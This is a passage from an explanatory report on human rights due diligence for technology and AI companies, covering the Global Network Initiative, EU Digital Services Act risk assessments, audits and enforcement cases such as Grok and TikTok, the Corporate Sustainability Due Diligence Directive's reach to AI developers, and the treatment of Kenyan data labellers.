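Some companies are also cutting the staff who would do the assessments. In April 2026, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked 54 leading American companies about their human rights teams. Of the 13 that answered, five had reduced staff and three had cut budgets, one of them by 40%. Eight had kept their teams the same size or enlarged them. The survey can't show how common the cuts are, because few companies answered and those that had made deep cuts had little reason to. It also covered many industries, so it doesn't show what AI developers have done.

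### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the main attempt to have outsiders check technology companies' human rights work. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with campaign groups, academics and investors, after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them jail a journalist. Meta joined later. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to be members.

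Members promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments make demands, and an assessor reviews each company every two or three years. The company chooses the assessor from a GNI-approved list and pays for the work. The assessor interviews staff, reads internal policies and examines a selection of real cases, such as a government's order to hand over a user's messages. The report then goes to GNI's board, which includes other member companies, campaigners, academics and investors. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles and improving over time.

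The assessor's report stays confidential. GNI publishes the board's verdict and a general account of the round, usually without the details of individual cases. There is a reasonable case for this confidentiality, since some laws forbid companies from revealing government demands, and companies would probably show outsiders much less if they expected to read about it in the press. The board's non-company members can also question a company about decisions that no court or journalist would normally see.

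But because of this secrecy, people whose messages a company handed over can't learn from the assessment whether it treated their case properly. Companies can also withhold legally privileged material and trade secrets from the assessors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in 2013 because American surveillance law prevented member companies from speaking freely about what the government made them do. In the first three rounds of assessments, GNI's board found every company was acting in good faith. They may all have been, but as with factory audits, the company under review picks and pays the assessor, and nobody independently repeats the work.

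The Global Network Initiative (GNI) asks companies for more openness than its own process provides. Its October 2025 *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* advises them to assess high-risk AI products in detail and publish the findings. It also advises them to check whether government demands are legal, legitimate, necessary and proportionate, and to challenge or limit any that are not. AI safety staff should take part in these decisions, because a government's demand can undermine their work too. The Department of Defense made a demand of this kind to Anthropic that autumn. GNI can't require a company to refuse such a demand, or protect it from the government if it does.

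## What did mandatory risk assessment change at large online platforms?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires by law much of what GNI asks its members to do voluntarily. Since 2023, the largest online services have had to assess the harm their products may do, reduce it, submit to an outside audit and publish the results. No other law comes as close to compulsory due diligence on a digital product. The assessments and audits seem to have changed few products by themselves. Most of the known changes came after the European Commission intervened. The Commission acted too late to prevent the harm done with Grok's image tools on X.

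### How the yearly cycle works

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services one by one and supervises them itself.

Under Article 34, a designated service must assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children and people's mental health. The company must examine how the service's design, including its recommendation algorithms, adds to these risks. It must also do a separate assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The company weighs severity together with probability, whereas under the Guiding Principles severity comes first.

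Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify. Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which the company chooses and pays. If the auditor finds fault, the company has a month to set out what it will change or explain why it won't. It must publish the assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, but can remove confidential material. As a result, the 2023 assessments did not become public until November 2024.

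Approved outside researchers can also study the risks by requesting a company's internal data through a national regulator, under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Fines for breaking the act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The cycle leaves out remedy. The act gives users a right to seek compensation for a breach, but Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can themselves enforce the act against the largest services.

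### What the companies write

The first assessments added little, if anything, to what the companies had already published in their content policies and terms of service, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. They were also hard to compare because regulators had prescribed no method. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reports that among eight social media services, only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, took the same approach.

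Later assessments are more specific. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now check their child protection against guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added the risk that criminals recruit children through the app. Google added the risks that people use AI to think about suicide and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Companies seem to respond when a regulator spells out what it expects, though Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents don't show whether users are safe.

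Researchers complain most about missing evidence. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, argues that the first assessments neglected the role of platform design and included too little of the data behind their conclusions. ECNL, a European civil society organisation, argues in *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) that a good assessment should let outsiders do their own analysis.

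Nobody appears to have counted how often companies consulted the people at risk. The act requires little consultation. Its preamble says companies should involve affected groups "where appropriate", and they must publish information only about consultations they held. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) proposes a more demanding method, a decision tree for assessing effects on fundamental rights that includes identifying the groups affected.

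A company can also identify a risk year after year without doing enough about it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of this over scam advertisements, which often use faked images of public figures to promote investments. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had listed the risk in its first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram, but the risk stayed largely unchanged, and Meta lacked adequate measures to detect the fake accounts that posted these advertisements in bulk. The findings are preliminary and Meta can still contest them. If they stand, four years of compulsory assessment did not get Meta to deal properly with a harm it had identified itself, although the assessments gave the regulator evidence that Meta knew about it.

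### What the auditors found

Three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a small firm, audited Wikipedia. KPMG (2026) compared the first two rounds of audits, including its own.

| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
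| No overall opinion | 0 | 2 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look worse than the audits' findings on individual duties, because failing a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. In the second round, companies had the most trouble with the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what was decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors rated compliance with this duty negative in 43% of their reports.

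The auditors were much more generous on the risk duties themselves. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports. Most opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive, some with comments, because auditors largely checked only whether the company had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure. Few companies fail such a test, and passing it is little evidence that the measures work.

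The auditors gave no opinion on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating them. This left the public without an independent opinion on the services that worried the regulator most. An industry group of accountancy firms had recommended withholding an opinion in such cases, saying that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared being contradicted later.

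X was the only company to receive negative opinions on the risk duties. Its auditor, FTI, found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X declined to follow FTI's advice, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the next audit it hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no opinion on anything under investigation. X replaced its one critical auditor with a firm it could expect to say less. It could not have done so if somebody else had assigned the auditor, as in Gujarat. Companies may change auditors for good reasons, though, and some EU rules on auditing require it.

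Auditors also have no power to enforce their opinions. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children two years in a row, and Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its site. It says checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy.

### Fines for specific rules and fines for poor assessment

The Commission can fairly easily establish a breach of the act's specific rules, such as the duty to keep a searchable archive of advertisements, but to enforce the risk duties it has to show that a platform's assessment or safeguard was inadequate.

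| Company and subject | Kind of duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X: deceptive design, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Specific rules | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| Temu: illegal products | Risk assessment | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| AliExpress: illegal products | Risk assessment and mitigation | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| TikTok: addictive design, harmful "rabbit holes" | Risk assessment and mitigation | Preliminary findings, February and November 2026 |
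| Meta: reporting tools and appeals | Specific rules | Binding commitments, December 2026 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | Risk assessment and mitigation | Preliminary findings, December 2026 |

The Temu case shows how a regulator can judge a risk assessment. In its assessment, Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, had relied on general information about online retail rather than evidence about its own site. The European Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts a child could choke on, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu had also failed to examine how its recommendations and its payments to influencers might spread such products.

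Like the engineers in Gujarat, the Commission repeated the measurement instead of reviewing the paperwork. This made it possible to tell an adequate process from one that was only documented. It was also slow. The Commission opened the case in October 2024 and issued the fine 19 months later.

The fines are much larger than the damages against Yves Rocher, but small for the companies. Temu's parent, PDD Holdings, had revenue of about $54 billion in 2024, so Temu's fine was roughly 0.4% of a year's sales. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that AliExpress still called its fine disproportionate and said it invests heavily in risk assessment and product safety. Both companies must also carry out plans to correct the faults. The plans were due only in August and October 2026, so it is too early to say whether shoppers now encounter fewer dangerous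 products.

The first two fines for breaching the risk duties both went to Chinese marketplaces. This may be because a laboratory can prove that a charger is unsafe, while the harm done by a video feed is harder to measure. Politics may matter too, since the US government is pressing the EU to enforce the act less strictly, and most of the social media companies under investigation are American. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began collecting evidence for its own evaluation of the act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

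### TikTok Lite and other changed decisions

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for vouchers. The European Commission feared that this would encourage addiction, especially among children, and on 17 April it demanded the risk assessment that TikTok should have made before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently.

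This is the clearest case of the risk duties changing a decision. TikTok had already launched the programme and evidently wanted to keep it, but backed down within days of a specific threat. The rules required an assessment before launch, so the Commission could act because the assessment was missing, without having to prove that anyone had become addicted, which would have taken longer. But the Commission never ruled on whether the rewards were dangerous, and TikTok could give up a new programme in two countries without changing its main app.

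TikTok is fighting much harder over that app. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks of features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and suggested that it change the design. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission added a finding about "rabbit holes", in which the app recommends one video after another about sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. A final decision against TikTok could force it to change the core of its business, which no case under the risk duties has yet done.

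Specific rules have changed products too. In 2024, after a complaint from campaign groups and questions from the Commission, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target Europeans by the groups they had joined, which could reveal their religion or politics. In December 2026 Meta promised simpler tools for reporting illegal content and more ways to challenge its moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). These changes are narrower than a redesigned feed, but a regulator can easily check whether a company has made them.

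### Grok's sexualised images

Since 2024, X has built Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, into its platform. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used it to undress women and children in photographs, often by replying to a post with a short request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images sexualised children, a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

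X does not appear to have published any pre-release assessment of these functions. Vergnolle examined three of X's annual assessments and found that none covered Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described its controls as adequate. According to Scott and Jahangir, X's 2026 assessment acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treats them mostly as something people make elsewhere and bring to X.

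The Commission was slower to act than it had been with TikTok.

- On 19 September 2025 it asked X about Grok, including antisemitic posts that the chatbot had written that summer.
- On 8 January 2026, with the images already spreading, it ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.
- X limited image generation to paying subscribers the next day. A few days later it announced measures to stop anyone from editing real people into revealing clothing.
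- On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it had sent the required assessment before release.
- On 3 December, more than ten months later, the case was still open.

X changed the tool before the investigation formally opened. By then the British regulator Ofcom had already started its own investigation, and the public outcry was worldwide, so the European law may have contributed, but nobody can credit it with the change. The change was also incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing an investigation by the magazine Wired, reports that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's own website in June.

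A dispute over what X's assessments had to cover may explain part of the delay. Grok runs both inside X and as a separate app and website, and X's assessments covered only what X chose to include. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. That seems right for the version built into X, which published its pictures directly to users' feeds. She wants the Commission to rule that a platform cannot leave out a service it has integrated.

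A proper assessment would almost certainly have identified the danger, because apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, but whether it would have stopped the release is less certain. Grok's image tool had launched with a "spicy mode", and according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, the company's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A company with those priorities might have recorded the risk and released the feature anyway. A threat to suspend the feature, like the one that made TikTok act in two days, would probably have had more effect than the assessment.

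Outsiders might have warned of the problem earlier if they had been able to study the platform. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, was building a system to find tools that make such images, and says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked its work. The Commission fined X in 2025, partly for denying researchers data, and in July 2026 approved X's plan to correct the breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

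The act offers very little to the people in the pictures. Any fine goes to public funds, and only users of the service have a right to compensation under the act. A woman whose photograph someone else uploaded may never have had an account, in which case she would have to rely on other laws.

### ChatGPT comes under the act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest rules. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of its search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. It had already reported 120 million the previous October, well above the threshold, so the Commission took about ten months to act.

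The act's categories fit chatbots awkwardly. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites, but that the conclusion would have been different if it had been built into a social network, as Grok is. An AI product can therefore come under the act either as a search engine or as part of a designated platform. A chatbot that has fewer users or does not search may fall into neither category.

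OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It will have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks every year, reduce them, hire an auditor, publish the results and give approved researchers data. Its assessment should cover some of the harms in the wrongful-death suits, since the act lists serious effects on mental well-being as a risk. The act also lists effects on public security, which could arguably include helping someone plan an attack. But the designation applies to ChatGPT as a service and doesn't seem to cover the models OpenAI sells to other companies for their own products, such as hiring software.

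In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect that only supervision over the coming months will settle many of the open questions. An important one is when a new model counts as a feature with a critical impact on the risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search asked those companies for clearer internal policies on when a launch needs a prior assessment, but did not define which launches need one. If the Commission decides that a major new model in ChatGPT counts as such a feature, OpenAI will have to finish an assessment before Europeans can use the model, and the Commission could threaten to suspend the model, as it did with TikTok's rewards. If the Commission leaves the decision to OpenAI, the company could treat most new models as routine updates and cover them in the next annual assessment, months after their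 release.

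## Do due diligence laws reach frontier AI developers?

The Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT because so many Europeans use it to search the web. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) covers companies based on their size, regardless of what they make. From July 2029 it should apply to Google and Microsoft, and probably to OpenAI and Anthropic. They will have to look for abuses of the people who label their data and make their hardware. It is unsettled whether they must also address harm to their users, and the directive excludes most of what customers do with a model.

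### The directive after the 2026 amendments

The CSDDD is an EU directive, which means each member country has to write it into its own law. The EU adopted it in June 2024 and cut it back in February 2026, before any company had to comply. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, estimates that the change may remove 70% of the companies originally covered.

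| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' right to damages | EU-wide rules | Left to each country |
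| Last resort with an abusive supplier | End the relationship | Suspend it |
| Routine review of whether measures work | Every year | Every five years |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) still requires companies to carry out the OECD's six due diligence steps and run a complaints procedure. But companies may begin with reasonably available information, and need to look closely only where harm is most likely and most severe. They can question a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if they can't reasonably get the information elsewhere.

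The loss of the EU-wide rules on damages matters most to people outside Europe. The 2024 version required countries to apply their own liability rules even where foreign law would normally govern the claim, the approach that allowed the Paris court to hold Yves Rocher liable for dismissals in Turkey. Countries no longer have to do this. If national law makes a company liable for breaching its due diligence duties, the victim must still receive full compensation, has at least five years to sue, and can ask the court to order the company to hand over evidence.

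National regulators will enforce the directive, and they must be "legally and functionally independent". The instructions Germany's economy ministry gave its regulator in 2025 seem hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the amended text lets countries adjust the scope of their existing due diligence laws to match the directive, which makes Germany's plan to cover only about 150 companies harder to challenge in court.

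### American pressure for an exemption

The United States wants the directive narrowed further. In the trade deal the two sides reached at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, the EU promised to try to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. On 14 August 2026, the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said it was "time for the EU to deliver", according to Gulf Times' *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (Wälde, 2026) reported that the US government acknowledged some positive reforms but threatened to "take any actions necessary" against unreasonable burdens on American commerce.

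*The US Calls for CSDDD and CSRD Concessions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that the US wants the EU to delete the thresholds for non-EU companies, so that only their European subsidiaries could be covered. Those subsidiaries would have to meet the test for EU companies, which requires more than 5,000 employees, and OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have one that large. The US also wants regulators to base fines on European revenue alone and to presume that companies comply if they come from countries with high-quality regulation, among which it counts itself.

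The last demand is the weakest. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025), a law journal article, finds that the United States has no comprehensive supply-chain due diligence law, so it is unclear what an American developer would be presumed to have complied with. The complaint about reach is more reasonable, because an American supplier that makes goods only for Americans may have to answer questions if one of its customers is a large European company.

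The EU had apparently not met the demands by mid-November, when American trade associations were still complaining to Senate leaders that the directive threatened the U.S. economy and sovereignty (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD*, 2026).

### Which developers are large enough?

Johnston concluded that some due diligence laws apply to AI companies but that there are serious gaps. His results for the directive need recalculating because he used its old thresholds. The new threshold of €1.5 billion is roughly $1.75 billion, at about $1.17 to the euro.

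| Developer | Sales | Old thresholds | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Over $100 billion a year from Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Covered | Covered |
| Microsoft | $282 billion in the year to June 2025, about half of it outside the US | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI | Reportedly about $13 billion in 2025 | Covered if 4% came from the EU | Covered if 13% came from the EU |
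| Anthropic | Running at over $30 billion a year in April 2026 | Covered if 2% comes from the EU | Covered if 6% comes from the EU |
| Mistral (France) | Chief executive expected over €1 billion in 2026 | Covered once it has over 1,000 employees | Not covered |
| ByteDance (China) | $6.3 billion from TikTok in Britain and the rest of Europe in 2024 | Covered | Almost certainly covered |
| MiniMax (China) | Under $100 million worldwide in 2025 | Not covered | Not covered |

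Alphabet and Microsoft are so far above the threshold that they qualify even though these figures don't give separate EU totals. OpenAI and Anthropic probably qualify too, but this is less certain. Alphabet earns more than a quarter of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and any growth at OpenAI and Anthropic since these figures lowers the share they need to earn in the EU. ByteDance qualifies because of TikTok rather than its AI models, since the directive counts the whole group's turnover.

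A company has to pass the threshold two years in a row. For non-EU companies, the test uses the year before the last financial year, so when the duty starts in July 2029, the relevant years for them seem to be 2026 and 2027. A developer that grows very fast could be among the most powerful in the world for two or three years before the directive applies to it.

The definition of EU turnover may also matter. Anthropic sells Claude partly through American cloud companies, and if a German manufacturer buys it through one of them, the sale might count as Anthropic's European revenue or as the cloud company's. The US government has asked for a clearer definition, but its reason is that turnover helps decide which country's regulator is in charge.

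The thresholds treat European developers more leniently. A company with €10 billion in sales and 3,000 employees is exempt if it is French, but covered if it is American and earns enough of its sales in the EU. In the 2024 preamble, the Council of the European Union gave a practical reason for not applying the employee threshold to foreign companies, which is that the EU's legal concept of an employee does not transfer easily to other countries. The effect is large in an industry where a few thousand people can run a very big business. Mistral could sell more than many of the manufacturers covered by the directive and remain exempt for years.

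### Upstream and downstream

A covered company must examine its own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and those of business partners in its "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain covers partners' work "related to the production of goods or the provision of services by that company", including design, extraction of raw materials, manufacture and supply. Downstream, it covers only work "related to the distribution, transport and storage of a product of that company", and only if the partner does it for the company or on its behalf.

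The definition does not include customers who use the product. The preamble also excludes downstream partners connected with a company's services, and most developers sell access to a model as a service.

| Who might do harm | Does the developer have to examine it? |
|---|---|
| A mine, smelter, chip maker or server assembler | Yes, as an upstream partner |
| A cloud company that rents out computing power | Yes, as an upstream partner |
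| A data-labelling contractor | Yes, as an upstream partner |
| The developer itself, when it trains and runs the model | Yes, but it is disputed whether this includes harm to users |
| A firm that distributes a downloadable model for the developer | Perhaps, if the model counts as a product |
| An employer, police force or army that uses the model | No |
| A stranger who misuses a downloaded model | No |

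The directive goes further on hardware than the American conflict minerals law, which appears to exempt rented computing. A developer covered by the directive could not ignore the tantalum in its cloud provider's servers, but it may struggle to trace the metal because ore mixes in the smelter. New Chinese rules also restrict the supply-chain information that the directive requires companies to collect, according to *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026).

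Legislators knew about the downstream gap. While they were negotiating the directive, campaigners and investors asked them to cover the use of technology. In a letter that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*, they called for companies to examine how their products are designed, sold, deployed and used, both by the companies themselves and by others. They also criticised governments in the Council for trying to narrow the rules. The final text was close to the narrower version they had feared.

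The narrower rule is defensible, because a company that makes a general-purpose product can't investigate every buyer, and other EU laws already deal with privacy, product safety and exports. But it suits clothing much better than AI. The worst abuses connected with clothing usually happen before a shop sells it, while three of the four groups of harm from AI arise after the developer has trained the model.

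### Is harm to users part of a developer's "own operations"?

The limits on the chain of activities apply to business partners, not to the company's own operations, which the directive never defines. A lawyer for an injured user could therefore argue that the chain is irrelevant, because OpenAI itself trains the model, chooses its safeguards and runs it on servers under its control. On this argument, if the model's responses encourage a teenager to take his own life, the harm arises from OpenAI's own operations.

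Several parts of the text support this reading. Under the preamble, due diligence should cover harm during most of the "provision of services", including in the company's own operations. The directive also requires companies to change their "design and distribution practices" where necessary to prevent harm. There would be less reason to mention design or distribution if the duty covered only suppliers. The rights it protects include life, privacy and the health of children, all of which a chatbot can affect.

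The developer's lawyers could point to the definition of stakeholders, the people a company has to consult. It covers anyone the company's "products, services and operations" could directly affect. If operations already included the effects of products and services, legislators would not have needed to list all three. The duty to identify harm, by contrast, mentions only operations. The developer could also argue that the user's reading is too broad. Every manufacturer designs its own products, so a carmaker would have to treat each road accident as harm from its own operations, and the limits on the downstream chain would lose most of their purpose.

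The second argument is strong for cars but weaker for a hosted chatbot. A carmaker has finished its work by the time someone drives the car, but OpenAI's servers produce every answer in a conversation, and the company can change or stop the system while people are using it. For such a service, the claim that harm to users arises from the developer's operations seems stronger. No court has tested it, and the directive will not apply for another two and a half years.

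The argument gets weaker as the developer's own part in the harm shrinks. Suppose an employer uses a hosted model to screen job applications, and the model marks down older applicants. The developer trained the model and computes each score, but the employer decides whom to reject. A regulator could perhaps require the developer to test the model for age bias, since testing is the developer's own work. It could hardly require the developer to investigate the employer, because the preamble excludes downstream partners who use a service. If the employer had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers, the developer's operations would include only training the model and deciding to release it.

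In the TotalEnergies case, a French court treated customers' use of oil and gas as a risk of the company's own activities. The court applied French law, which has no equivalent of the chain of activities, so the judgment is only a loose guide to the directive. The European Commission has until July 2027 to publish guidelines on how companies should identify harm, and these could settle the question in practice. Individual countries could also act, because although they may not change the directive's main duties, they may add rules for "specific products, services or situations", which would probably allow a national law on the use of AI models.

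### The data labellers in Nairobi

Data labour is the clearest example of harm the directive would cover. In January 2023 Time magazine reported on Kenyan workers who had helped make ChatGPT safer. OpenAI needed labelled examples to build a filter that could recognise violent and sexual text. In late 2021 it signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi. About three dozen people there read descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide and labelled them by type.

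The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Workers told Time that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and that the reading had done them lasting psychological harm. Sama disputed the numbers, saying that it expected workers to get through 70 passages, that pay could reach $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also had to cover managers, buildings and other costs. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. In 2023, four former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

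Under the directive, Sama would be a direct upstream business partner, so OpenAI could not claim that the work was too remote. Even in the quick review that the directive calls scoping, OpenAI should have found a risk in paying people about $2 an hour to read about child abuse. It would then have had to take appropriate measures, which could include changing its own purchasing practices. It could have paid more, limited the hours anyone spent on the worst material, or required proper counselling in the contract.

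OpenAI would owe the workers a remedy only if it had caused the harm jointly with Sama. OpenAI told Time that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. But OpenAI probably was a joint cause of the psychological harm, because it chose the material and could foresee what reading it all day would do to people.

Doubling the pay of 36 people who earn $2 an hour for nine hours a day would cost about $14,000 a month. Because this is a small sum for OpenAI, a duty to look for such problems and correct them could well have changed its decision. For the same reason, we could infer little from a developer's good treatment of labellers about how it would behave when safety required giving up a product launch.

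The main Kenyan lawsuits concern similar work for a different customer. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator at Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that it had no presence in Kenya and that its courts had no power over the company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected these arguments in September 2024. Evidence filed in the second case that year included diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 moderators. The ruling on jurisdiction may help data labellers more than anything in the directive, because it lets them sue a foreign technology company where they live.

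By 2025 developers were also paying doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade difficult answers, often at good hourly rates. But many of them worked from task to task without job security. Workers in California sued two of the largest suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, for treating them as contractors rather than employees. In September 2025 Wired reported that more than 200 people who rated answers for Google's AI products had lost their jobs at a contractor amid a dispute over pay and conditions.

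Low-paid work continued in Nairobi, and early in 2026 Swedish newspapers reported that labellers at Sama were watching intimate footage recorded by people wearing Meta's smart glasses. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, which said that more than a thousand jobs would be lost. Under the directive, a company that suspends a supplier over an abuse has to give reasonable notice and try to limit the harm to workers. The directive would place fewer demands on a company that let a contract lapse and gave commercial reasons.

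A labeller could use the directive without going to court. She or her union could complain to the developer. If the complaint were well founded, the developer would have to treat the harm as one it had identified and act on it. She could also report the developer to a European regulator, which must assess her concerns and explain its conclusion. Winning damages in Europe would be much harder, because she would need a European court willing to hear a Kenyan's claim against an American company and a national law that made the company liable.

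### Is the largest fine large enough?

The maximum fine, three per cent of a year's turnover, is about eleven days' revenue. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of receiving that fine, the expected cost of breaking the rules is about one day's revenue.

Suppose a developer with annual sales of $30 billion has a new model ready, and proper due diligence would delay its release by a month. The maximum fine for skipping due diligence is $900 million, and the expected fine is $90 million. If the model raises sales by 10%, releasing it a month earlier brings in an extra $250 million. If half of that remains after the cost of running the model, the company gains $125 million, which is $35 million more than the expected fine. Skipping due diligence would remain profitable until the chance of the maximum fine rose to about one in seven.

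The 10% and the half are assumptions. At the same profit margin, the expected fine would exceed the gain if the model raised sales by less than about 7%. But a leading developer may care more about its position than about one month's sales, since customers who move to a competitor's better model may not come back. Including that loss would make an early release even more attractive.

The expected fine in this example is probably too high, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. Temu's fine was far below the Digital Services Act's ceiling, and Germany's regulator imposed no fines in 2024. The directive also mainly requires adequate effort rather than specific results, which makes a breach harder to prove. If the EU accepted the American demand to count only European revenue, a developer with 15% of its sales there would face a maximum fine of less than two days' worldwide revenue.

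Regulators calculate the maximum fine from turnover in the year before their decision, so a developer's fast growth can weaken or strengthen the penalty. If its sales triple in a year, the maximum fine is less than four days of its current revenue. But if the decision comes several years after the breach, the maximum is based on sales that may be much larger than when the company broke the rules.

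The calculation also leaves out everything except the fine. A regulator must publish its decision, which could embarrass the developer in front of customers and help people who want to sue. Public bodies may consider compliance when they award contracts. Most due diligence would not delay a model by a month. Paying labellers properly would not delay it at all, so even a small expected fine should make proper pay worthwhile.

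The largest omission is the regulator's power to give orders. It can order a company to stop breaking the rules and impose interim measures if there is an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm. If the EU provided 15% of the $30 billion developer's sales, an order that kept its model off the EU market for a month would cost it about $375 million in revenue, four times the expected fine. A threat of this kind made TikTok suspend its rewards programme in two days. But a regulator can use these powers only against a breach of the directive. If the courts decide that harm to users is not part of a developer's own operations, the regulator could order OpenAI to change how it treats labellers in Nairobi but would have no power under the directive to keep a dangerous model off the market.

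## Can the method handle the risks of general-purpose AI?

Lawmakers could close the directive's downstream gap by extending the duty to what people do with a model. That would be worth doing only if due diligence can handle those uses. It works fairly well where a developer can measure the harm or knows the customer. For catastrophic misuse and loss of control, it gives a developer good reason to look at the danger first, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding when the danger is too great to go ahead.

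### What the OECD asks of AI companies

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies the OECD's six due diligence steps to AI. All OECD member countries, 17 other governments and the EU support the guidance (Abelson and Bijelic 2026, *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*). It is voluntary, but National Contact Points can draw on it when they handle complaints.

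The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do:

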